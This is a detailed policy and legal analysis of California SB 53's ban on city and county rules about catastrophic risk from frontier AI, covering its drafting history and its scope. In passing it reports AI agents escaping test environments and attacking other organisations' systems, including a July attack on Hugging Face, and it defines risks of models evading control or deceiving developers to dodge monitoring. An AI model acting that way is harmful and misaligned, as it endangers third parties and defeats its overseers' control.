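# California SB 53's ban on city and county rules about catastrophic risk from frontier AI

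## What is SB 53, and what does it forbid cities and counties to do?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a 2025 California law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Its effective date is January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, describes it in *California's SB 53* as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares them with California's.

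Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with what frontier AI developers must publish and report. One sentence near the end, Section 5(f), overrides city, county and local-agency rules on how these developers manage the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 grew out of a stricter Wiener bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly independent audits, safety protocols before training began, and a "kill switch" to shut a model down. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "very light-touch", and Jefferson Public Radio, in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), describes it as a compromise that substitutes transparency for regulatory control.

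*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains SB 53's light-touch approach as a response to a dilemma, since early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it. AEI's report also defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

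### Who has to comply

SB 53's coverage depends first on the model. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (elementary calculations on a chip). This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which further shape how the model behaves, so splitting training into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

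A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties and all the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Brookings, another Washington think tank, estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among them.

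Because these thresholds will become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final version leaves any change to the Legislature.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

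The duties on developers and the ban on local rules both depend on one defined term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
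- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both harm on a set scale and one of the listed kinds of incident. A model that rejected a million job applicants because of their race would do great damage but fall outside the definition, because nothing on the list describes it. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents the scale of harm and the kinds of incident as if any one of them were enough.

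SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

### What developers must do

The central duty of each large frontier developer is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

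Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and must describe them and keep to them. No public body decides whether they are good enough. A company may change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report on or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.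 Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be a local police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Jefferson Public Radio reported in September 2026 that advocates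 of tougher regulation wanted a lower threshold for reporting, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

Cities and counties have little access to these reports. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list cities or counties as recipients. The reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets the public request government documents. That leaves an anonymised annual summary, which the Office must send to the Legislature and the Governor from 2027.

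SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow definition to late amendments. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

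### Who can enforce it

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General, not a city attorney or a resident, can sue for this penalty, though an employee who suffers retaliation can bring their own lawsuit. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also produce transparency and incident reports, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

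Section 5(c) of SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with duties under other laws, so older law still applies. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older law in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes in its caption. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

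### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, Congress and federal agencies make law for the whole country, each state makes law for itself, and cities, counties and local agencies make ordinances and rules for their own areas. Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the law of a lower one. Federal law can preempt state and local law, and state law can preempt local law.

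A preemptive law can be a floor, which overrides only weaker rules from lower levels of government, or a ceiling, which overrides stronger ones too. The federal and California minimum wages are floors. California sets a higher minimum than the federal one, and a number of its cities set theirs higher still, so employers in those cities have to pay the city's rate. Some other states have barred their cities from going above the state's minimum wage, which makes it a ceiling on what cities can require, though employers can still pay more.

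California restricts cities in this way in other fields too, especially housing. A state law, SB 9, lets the owner of an urban single-family lot split it and build up to four homes. Cities responded by adopting detailed standards on height, size and distance from the property line. Another state law, in effect since January 2025, reduced what cities may require of these projects, as the law firm Best Best & Krieger explains in *SB 450*.

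*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Newsom asked Congress and President Donald Trump to adopt California's framework, or else to use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would let the state go further than the federal rule. SB 53 does not let cities go further than the state's own rule on catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

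Federal law could also preempt SB 53 itself. Under Section 5(e), the Act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Preemption was a real threat while the bill was in the Legislature. Government Technology reported in 2025 that Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation.

### What Section 5(f) takes away

Amendments in September 2025 added Section 5(f) to the bill shortly before the final votes. The section preempts any rule, regulation, code, ordinance or other law of a city, county or local agency that is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" with respect to how they manage catastrophic risk. It applies to rules adopted on or after January 1, 2025, which is a year before SB 53 took effect and, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, six days before Wiener introduced the bill.

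If San Francisco passed an ordinance requiring every large frontier developer with offices in the city to have an independent auditor test its models before release, Section 5(f) of SB 53 would override it, even though SB 53 doesn't forbid developers to hire such auditors and the ordinance wouldn't weaken the state's requirements. The clause has no exception for stricter local rules. It has no exception for identical rules either, so it would also override an ordinance that copied SB 53 into a city's code and told the city attorney to enforce it. In less clear cases, whether the clause applies depends on the exact meaning of words like "specifically".

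Developers may do more than SB 53 requires, but cities and counties may not require them to. The state can still raise the requirements and is under pressure to do so. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as setting up a framework for independent audits and a registry of AI auditors, but neither law requires companies to use the auditors.

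In November the Governor of California went further in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Its recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards instead of the companies, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. These are proposals. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly.

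Anyone who wants requirements of that kind now has to get them from the state or from the federal government, which could override the state. This formally leaves fewer ways for stronger requirements to arise, since none of California's 58 counties and more than 480 cities may make rules on this subject. The practical loss could still be small if no city would have acted, or if a court would have struck down what it passed, but it could be large if cities tend to act first and the Legislature tends to follow them.

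## How did the ban on local rules enter the bill?

SB 53 contained nothing about cities or counties for its first eight months. The ban on local rules first appeared in the September 5, 2025 version, eight days before the Legislature passed the bill. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee listed the ban among thirteen changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Neither the committee's hearing nor the letters printed in legislative staff's analyses show who asked for it.

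### The veto and the working group

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, would have given the state far more control over developers than SB 53 does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis John Bennett wrote for a September 11 hearing, describes the older bill. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update, by regulation, which models the law covered, and would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose model killed or injured people could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing that trained it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

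The bill passed the Legislature with broad support, but the technology industry fought it as a threat to innovation. Several federal officials from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, made the same criticism, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it rested on evidence. In the passages that Bennett reprints, Newsom discusses the state and the federal government but doesn't mention cities.

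Bennett's summary of SB 1047 covers the bill's board, audits, penalties and rules for computing clusters, but doesn't mention a ban on local rules. This is only weak evidence that SB 1047 lacked one, because a summary can leave out a short clause. For example, the Senate's analysis of SB 53 leaves out Section 5(f).

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. They also urged lawmakers to keep a way to update the thresholds that decide who is covered and to replace measures that stop working. Bennett quotes the report to explain most parts of SB 53 but cites nothing from it to support the ban on local rules.

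### Eight months without a ban

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summary, or digest, of each of the bill's ten versions. Matching these digests to the dates in LegiScan's history shows when each part of the bill was added or removed.

| Version (2025) | Main content or change | Ban on local rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Statement of intent to legislate on frontier models | No |
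| February 27 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | No |
| March 27 and May 23 | Adjustments to the February text | No |
| July 8 | Published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports; Attorney General may redefine who is covered | No |
| July 17 | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No |
| September 2 | Audits removed | No |
| September 5 | Attorney General loses the power to redefine who is covered; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
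| Final text, signed September 29 | Digest describes the ban in the same words as on September 5 | Yes |

The bill that the Senate passed 37–0 in May was therefore much smaller. It protected whistleblowers and planned a computing cluster. The duties to publish and report came in July, after the working group had finished. On July 16 the Assembly privacy committee approved the bill 10–0, added the audits, and exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue. The audits would not start until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow (Bennett 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*).

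The July text gave the Attorney General limited power over who had to comply. From January 1, 2027, his regulations would define "large developer", and he could revise the definition every year without a new bill. He could include only well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If he concluded that smaller or less advanced developers had become dangerous, he had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

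That power was still in the bill on September 2. The Assembly's floor analysis of that version, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists it among the major provisions and mentions no ban on local rules. By then legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

### The amendments of September 5

Three days later the Assembly amended the bill again, on the floor. The new version removed the Attorney General's power to issue regulations and instead required the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the Legislature. The department can only advise, but it must weigh many of the factors the Attorney General would have weighed, such as thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The Office of Emergency Services gained a small power to issue regulations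 accepting compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's.

The September 5 amendments also added the ban on local rules. Under the September 2 text, the Attorney General could have widened the law's coverage by regulation, and a city could at least have tried to add its own requirements. After the amendments, only the Legislature could do either. One of the bill's findings is that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

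Because the Assembly had changed the bill so much, it sent it back to the privacy committee for a hearing on September 11. Bennett's analysis for that hearing contains the only official explanation of the ban in the analyses. "To address opposition concerns", he wrote, the bill had been narrowed in several significant ways since the committee's 10–0 vote, and he listed thirteen of them. Some removed outside checks on developers:

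- the independent audits;
- the Attorney General's power to issue regulations;
- whistleblower protection for contractors.

Other changes lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and stopped counting a false statement as a violation if the developer had made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Others reduced what the public would see, for example by having developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use instead of publishing the assessments.

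The ban is twelfth on the list, and the whole entry reads "Preemption of local regulation of frontier models". That wording is broader than the clause, which is limited to catastrophic risk. Bennett's comments then explain several other changes, including the loss of the audits and of the Attorney General's power, but they don't mention the ban again.

His list also combines two rounds of amendments. The Assembly removed the audits on September 2, before the ban existed, so the list alone cannot show that the two changes were part of the same bargain. It does show that staff saw both as concessions to the bill's opponents. The Assembly's floor analysis of the September 5 version, also titled *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), lists the same thirteen items under "Recent amendments" without giving reasons for them.

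The Senate had even less information about the ban. Its committees had considered the bill in the spring, before the ban was added, so none of them examined the ban. The Senate voted on it only once, when it decided whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for that vote, describes the amendments in one sentence and lists nine provisions of the bill, but mentions the ban in neither place. Staff wrote the analysis quickly. It gives the Assembly's vote as 45–7 and notes that no roll call was available, whereas LegiScan records 59–7. It also reprints a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power the amendments had removed. The digest printed with the bill did mention the ban, in a single sentence.

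The committee passed the amended bill 12–1 on September 11. The Assembly passed it the next day, and the Senate accepted the amendments 29–8 on September 13. Newsom signed it on September 29. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presented the law as a way to boost innovation while protecting public safety.

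### What supporters and opponents asked for

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: the youth-led AI policy organisation Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. By the September hearing, the committee listed more than fifty supporters, including the state's labour federation, the University of California, Common Sense Media, many AI safety and child-protection groups, and one frontier developer, Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that frontier AI safety should ideally be handled federally rather than through "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Its letter doesn't mention city or county rules.

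Five business groups opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it further. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that OpenAI warned lawmakers they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 state environmental law that Albergotti blames for long court battles over building. OpenAI's comparison was about where a modest state law can lead, and Albergotti reports no complaint from the companies about cities.

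The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent the committee a joint letter on the September 5 version. They made several requests:

- The law should cover models according to their risk, whatever the size of the company.
- A developer should not answer for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.
- The state should drop or better protect the quarterly summaries of internal risk, which hackers might want.
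- Existing whistleblower law should stay as it was.
- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation, and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

None of these requests concerns local rules. But the associations wrote after the ban had entered the bill, so they had no reason to ask for it. They thanked Wiener for improvements made "over the last several weeks" without naming the ban. Bennett also printed only part of the letter, and the associations had sent an earlier letter in July. The Chamber of Progress letter in the September 2 floor analysis is better evidence, because staff printed it with a version of the bill that had no ban. In it, the group criticizes the definition of catastrophic risk, the coverage threshold and the paperwork, but does not ask for protection from local rules.

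Nobody spoke for local government either, and no city, county or association of local governments registered as a supporter or opponent of the bill. Local officials may not have cared about the ban, or may not have known about it. It had been public for six days when the committee met, and Bennett cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The hearing was short, and the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited each side to two witnesses with two minutes each. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener goes through the amendments, including the Attorney General's lost power and the new penalty, but doesn't mention the ban. Other members asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, whether criminals would obey it, and how it would reach companies outside California, but nobody asked about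 cities. Wiener answered the question about out-of-state companies by saying that ideally one federal regulation would apply everywhere, but that Congress had never passed "even a basic data privacy law".

### The resemblance to California's privacy act

The ban's wording closely follows Section 1798.180 of the Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. That act gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them, and Section 1798.180 bars competing local laws. Both clauses list the same kinds of local law in the same order (rules, regulations, codes, ordinances and other laws), then the same kinds of local body, from cities and counties down to local agencies. Whoever drafted Section 5(f), which contains the ban, probably started from the privacy act or from a common template. The resemblance is not evidence of who wanted the clause,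 since a drafter could use a template for anyone's request.

The privacy act's clause overrides local rules regardless of when they were adopted, while SB 53's ban reaches back only to January 1, 2025. SB 53's ban also covers a smaller subject and requires a closer link to it. The privacy act's clause covers local rules "regarding" a business's collection and sale of consumers' personal information. According to the California Legislature's digest, SB 53 covers local rules "specifically related" to regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

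The third difference is that the privacy act's clause begins by declaring its subject "a matter of statewide concern", while SB 53 has no such declaration. California courts use that phrase for subjects on which state law can override even a city with its own charter. SB 53's sixteen opening findings cover California's lead in AI, the value of transparency and the danger of catastrophic risks, but none mentions cities or explains why they should not regulate these risks. The omission matters mainly if a charter city challenges the ban in court.

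### Who wanted the ban, and why

Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and "stakeholders", and Wiener gave a similar account. The hearing and the analyses don't show who asked for the ban. It could have been Newsom's staff, a trade association, a single company or Wiener's own office.

The documented reason for the ban is Bennett's phrase about opposition concerns, which he applied to the whole list. Any more specific motive is inference. Most likely, companies facing a new state law wanted assurance that no city would add a second one, and the Governor's office, which had asked for a balanced law, saw no harm in agreeing. The ban's starting date fits this account, because it would also override any ordinance a city passed while the bill was pending. Nobody at the hearing or in the printed letters named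 a city planning such an ordinance.

The sponsors may also have found the ban an easy concession. They had already lost the audits, a loss they could measure against the working group's advice on independent evaluation. Giving up local rules that no one had yet proposed would have seemed minor by comparison, especially with no city or county there to object.

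## Which local rules does the ban cover, and which does it leave alone?

Legislative staff labeled the ban "local regulation of frontier models", which would cover almost any city rule about these systems. Section 5(f) covers less, and its exact wording determines how much less and therefore how much the sponsors gave up.

Lawyers' summaries of the ban are brief. Kilpatrick Townsend's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (2025), a law firm's client alert, uses the narrower description, that the ban overrides local measures that "specifically regulate frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk". ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), another firm's alert, doesn't mention the ban. Any detailed account of the ban's boundaries is therefore an inference from the text of SB 53.

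Under Section 5(b), courts must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, but developers and cities could both use that instruction. A developer would cite the finding that calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" as a sign that the California Legislature wanted one set of rules. A city would cite the finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", and argue that a stricter local rule serves that purpose.

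### Which laws, from which bodies, and since when

The ban lists rules, regulations, codes, ordinances and "other law". Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, so "other law" probably means other binding enactments, such as a charter amendment. A resolution that only states an opinion is not a law in this sense.

It is harder to say whether the ban covers a condition in a single building permit. A "law" could mean only a general rule, which would exclude a single permit condition, or it could mean any binding requirement. The difference matters because a city that cannot pass an audit ordinance might try to require the audit as a permit condition instead. If the city did this for every applicant, a court would probably treat the condition as a rule.

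The ban applies to cities, counties, municipalities, a "city and county" (San Francisco is the only one) and local agencies. SB 53 does not define "local agency". The term could be read broadly to include school districts, ports, transit agencies and regional air districts, or narrowly to include only bodies that make rules for the public as a city does. The ban does not list state bodies, so it does not cover a University of California purchasing policy.

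The ban does not mention voters. Californians can adopt city ordinances by ballot initiative, and supporters of one could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the voters, not the city, adopted it. That argument would probably fail, because an ordinance that voters approve is still a city ordinance. In *AIDS Healthcare Foundation v. Bonta* (2024), a California appeals court held that a state housing law does not violate the constitutional right of initiative, even though it lets cities and counties override caps on housing density, including caps that voters had made mandatory.

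The ruling only partly matches SB 53, because the housing law lets local officials decide parcel by parcel whether to override a cap. The court contrasted this with invalidating every cap in the state. Section 5(f) of SB 53 overrides every local law that fits its description.

Ordinances adopted before January 1, 2025 stay in force, but it is unclear how the ban treats an older ordinance that a city later amends or re-adopts as part of a whole code. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only the new wording, while on a broad reading it covers the whole re-adopted text. The difference would matter only to a city that already had a rule on frontier developers.

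### "Specifically related to"

One half of this phrase suggests a broad ban and the other a narrow one. "Related to" can be very broad. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the US Supreme Court read "relating to" in a federal airline law to cover state action with "a connection with or reference to" fares, routes or services. It therefore barred states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. A developer could ask a California court to read SB 53 as broadly.

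But the airline law did not contain the word "specifically", and courts try to give every word some effect. The word most naturally limits SB 53's ban to rules aimed at frontier developers and their catastrophic risks. General rules that happen to apply to these companies, such as a fire code or a city minimum wage, would then fall outside the ban.

The meaning of "specifically" determines whether a city could avoid the ban by requiring audits of "every company that develops AI" without mentioning frontier developers. If the word means that a rule must single these developers out, the ordinance survives. If a court looks instead at what the ordinance does, it may find that the ban applies because the duties make sense only for companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. Most likely, the court would override the rule for frontier developers and leave it in force for everyone else. The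 city's case would be weaker the more its ordinance resembled SB 53, for example by setting capability thresholds or requiring security for model weights.

### "The regulation of frontier developers"

Regulating a company ordinarily means telling it what it must or must not do, with consequences if it doesn't comply. In this sense, a city isn't regulating a developer when it declines to buy its product or taxes it like any other business. A broader reading would also cover any use of a city's money or permits to change how developers handle safety. Most of the powers cities still have depend on a court choosing the ordinary meaning.

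Whether the ban covers a rule also depends on whom the rule regulates. The staff's label refers to frontier models, while Section 5(f) refers to frontier developers. Suppose a county barred hospitals from connecting any frontier model to life-support equipment without a safety review. That rule would fit the label, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it because it would bind hospitals rather than frontier developers. For the same reason, the ban probably wouldn't cover a city's rules for its own departments.

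The ban also covers more companies than SB 53's penalties do. If a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue fails to publish its transparency report, the state cannot fine it under SB 53, and the ban stops a city from imposing its own fine.

### "Their management of catastrophic risk"

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The definition for publication and incident reporting covers harm from frontier models, while the one for whistleblowers covers harm from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including smaller ones. Each definition applies only within its own chapter, and Section 5(f), which contains the ban on local rules, is in neither chapter.

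A city could still regulate catastrophic risk from the smaller models of a company like OpenAI if the ban uses the frontier-model definition, but not if it uses the whistleblower definition. The frontier-model definition seems the better fit because it is the one used for the duties that a local rule would duplicate. However, the instruction to construe the Act liberally gives developers an argument for the wider whistleblower definition.

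Cities could make a more ambitious argument from the word "management", but a court would be unlikely to accept it. SB 53 describes a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", as if these were three separate activities. A city lawyer could say that the ban covers managing risk but not assessing it, and so permits a local rule that requires only testing or disclosure. But SB 53 also forbids false statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", where the word must surely include testing. The city's reading would also leave a large gap in the ban, because most of SB 53's own duties concern assessment and disclosure.

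The harm thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are probably the most contestable boundary. A city might require developers to guard against a cyberattack that does $10 million in damage to a public hospital. Read literally, Section 5(f) would not ban that rule. Developers would argue that they use the same tests and safeguards for small and huge attacks, so the city would in effect be regulating how they manage catastrophic risk. The outcome would probably depend on how closely the city tied its requirements to the smaller harm.

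### Ten possible local measures

For most of the possible local measures considered here, some of them similar to bills in New York City, this wording makes clear whether the ban applies. These conclusions are all inferences and concern only Section 5(f), so a rule that escapes the ban may still conflict with another state or federal law.

| Local measure | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City licence or mandatory audit for frontier models | Overridden | It imposes a duty on frontier developers that concerns how they manage catastrophic risk |
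| Required shutdown mechanism | Overridden | Same reason; a rule for AI systems that the city itself runs would probably survive |
| City reward for whistleblowers at frontier developers | Unclear | The city pays and the developer need do nothing, but the programme is closely tied to the developer's safety duties |
| Purchasing rule that AI vendors show audited safety practices | Probably survives | The city is choosing what to buy |
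| Data-center zoning or moratorium | Survives if based on land use, power, water or noise | It concerns the site, not the model; a moratorium based on catastrophic risk would probably fall |
| General business tax | Survives | It applies to all businesses |
| Rule on chatbots and children | Survives | Harm to individual users is not catastrophic risk |
| Safety rule for developers that have never trained a model above 10^26 operations | Probably survives | They are not frontier developers |
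| Non-binding resolution | Survives | It imposes no duty |
| Local ballot measure | Same as an ordinance with the same content | Voters adopt it as city law |

The ban would block a city from imposing SB 1047's audits or shutdown mechanism on frontier developers, or its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. ZwillGen lists that deadline among the requirements that SB 53 omits.

A city whistleblower reward would be safest from the ban as a simple payment from city funds. If the ordinance also forbade retaliation or required developers to post notices, it would regulate them. Even with a simple payment, an employee who claimed the reward could lack legal protection. SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to city officials, so the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations and might not cover a report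 about a practice that is dangerous but legal.

The main obstacle to local chatbot rules is another 2025 state law, SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, AI systems designed to meet a user's social needs. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human, keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and remind children every three hours to take a break. A city that wanted different rules would have to show that they do not conflict with SB 243.

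Oddly, the threshold of 10^26 operations means a city may be free to regulate catastrophic risk from smaller developers even though it cannot regulate that risk from the companies with the most powerful models. Smaller developers would object that the Legislature wanted to avoid burdening them, as one of SB 53's findings states. They could add that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion of smaller models among the concessions to opponents. On this view, state law overrides local rules for smaller developers by implication, even though Section 5(f) does not mention such rules.

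Gun law shows how the Legislature can prevent that kind of argument. The California constitution gives cities and counties the police power, a general power to make local rules for health, safety and welfare that do not conflict with state law. *Local Authority to Regulate Firearms in California*, from the gun-control organisation Giffords, explains that a 2022 state law protects local gun rules at least as strict as the state's unless a state statute explicitly overrides them. SB 53 has no such provision. A city could still argue that the Legislature chose its words carefully in Section 5(f) and meant to leave other local rules alone.

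### Purchasing, zoning and taxes

Cities can still influence AI safety most directly through purchasing. A city could buy AI services only from vendors whose safety practices an independent auditor has checked. The ban does not mention purchasing, but a city could not use that omission to impose the same condition on private companies in the city.

A dispute over clean vehicles illustrates the difference between regulating others and buying for oneself. An air quality district in Southern California required public and private fleet operators to buy low-emission vehicles, and engine makers sued under the federal Clean Air Act, which preempts state and local emission standards. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that a rule about purchases could count as such a standard. Three years later a federal appeals court held that the district could still direct state and local governments' own purchases,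 because those governments were acting as customers. The case concerned federal preemption, so it would not bind a California court interpreting SB 53, but its reasoning also fits a city's rules for its own AI purchases.

A purchasing rule has to be closely tied to the purchase. If the city asks for evidence about the model it is buying, it is acting like any careful customer. If it refuses to deal with a company unless the company audits every model it makes, even ones the city will never use, the condition looks more like regulation. The rule's effect also depends on how much the developer wants the contract. Many vendors only resell or build on a frontier developer's model and may be unable to arrange an audit of it.

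Local zoning power has firm legal support. In *Big Creek Lumber Co. v. County of Santa Cruz* (2006), the California Supreme Court upheld a county ordinance that limited logging to certain zones. State law barred counties from regulating how companies conduct logging, but the ordinance dealt with where logging took place. By the same reasoning, a city can decide where data centers go, limit their noise and determine whether the local grid can support them, even when the tenant is a frontier developer.

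If council members justified a moratorium mainly by the danger of AI escaping human control, however, a developer could use their statements to argue that it was really about catastrophic risk. Zoning is poorly suited to reducing that risk anyway, because a company can train its models somewhere else.

Whether the ban covers a local tax depends on how the tax is designed. The ban does not cover a tax on the receipts of all large businesses, because that tax is not specifically related to frontier developers. It probably does cover a surcharge that only frontier developers pay and that the city refunds to those that pass a safety audit, since the surcharge's purpose would be to change how they manage risk. Any new local tax also needs the approval of local voters.

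### How the ban fits with Section 5(c)

Section 5(c) is a kind of savings clause, a provision that keeps other laws in force. Under it, SB 53's duties add to those under "other law" without relieving anyone of them, and they do not limit rights or remedies "under existing law".

If Section 5(c)'s reference to "other law" saved local ordinances, as a city could argue, the ban would have nothing to override. Courts usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and they try to give both some effect, which is easy here. Section 5(c) governs the effect of SB 53's duties, so a company can't defend itself against a negligence claim by pointing out that it published a framework. Section 5(f) overrides recent local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

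The ban leaves all other law in place, including state consumer protection and nuisance law, ordinary negligence law, federal law, and local laws that are general, older than 2025, or about some other subject. If a developer's server room violates a city's fire code, the city can enforce the code even if the developer complies fully with SB 53.

### What city attorneys can still do

The ban overrides laws that cities adopt, so it probably does not block a city attorney from suing under a state statute.

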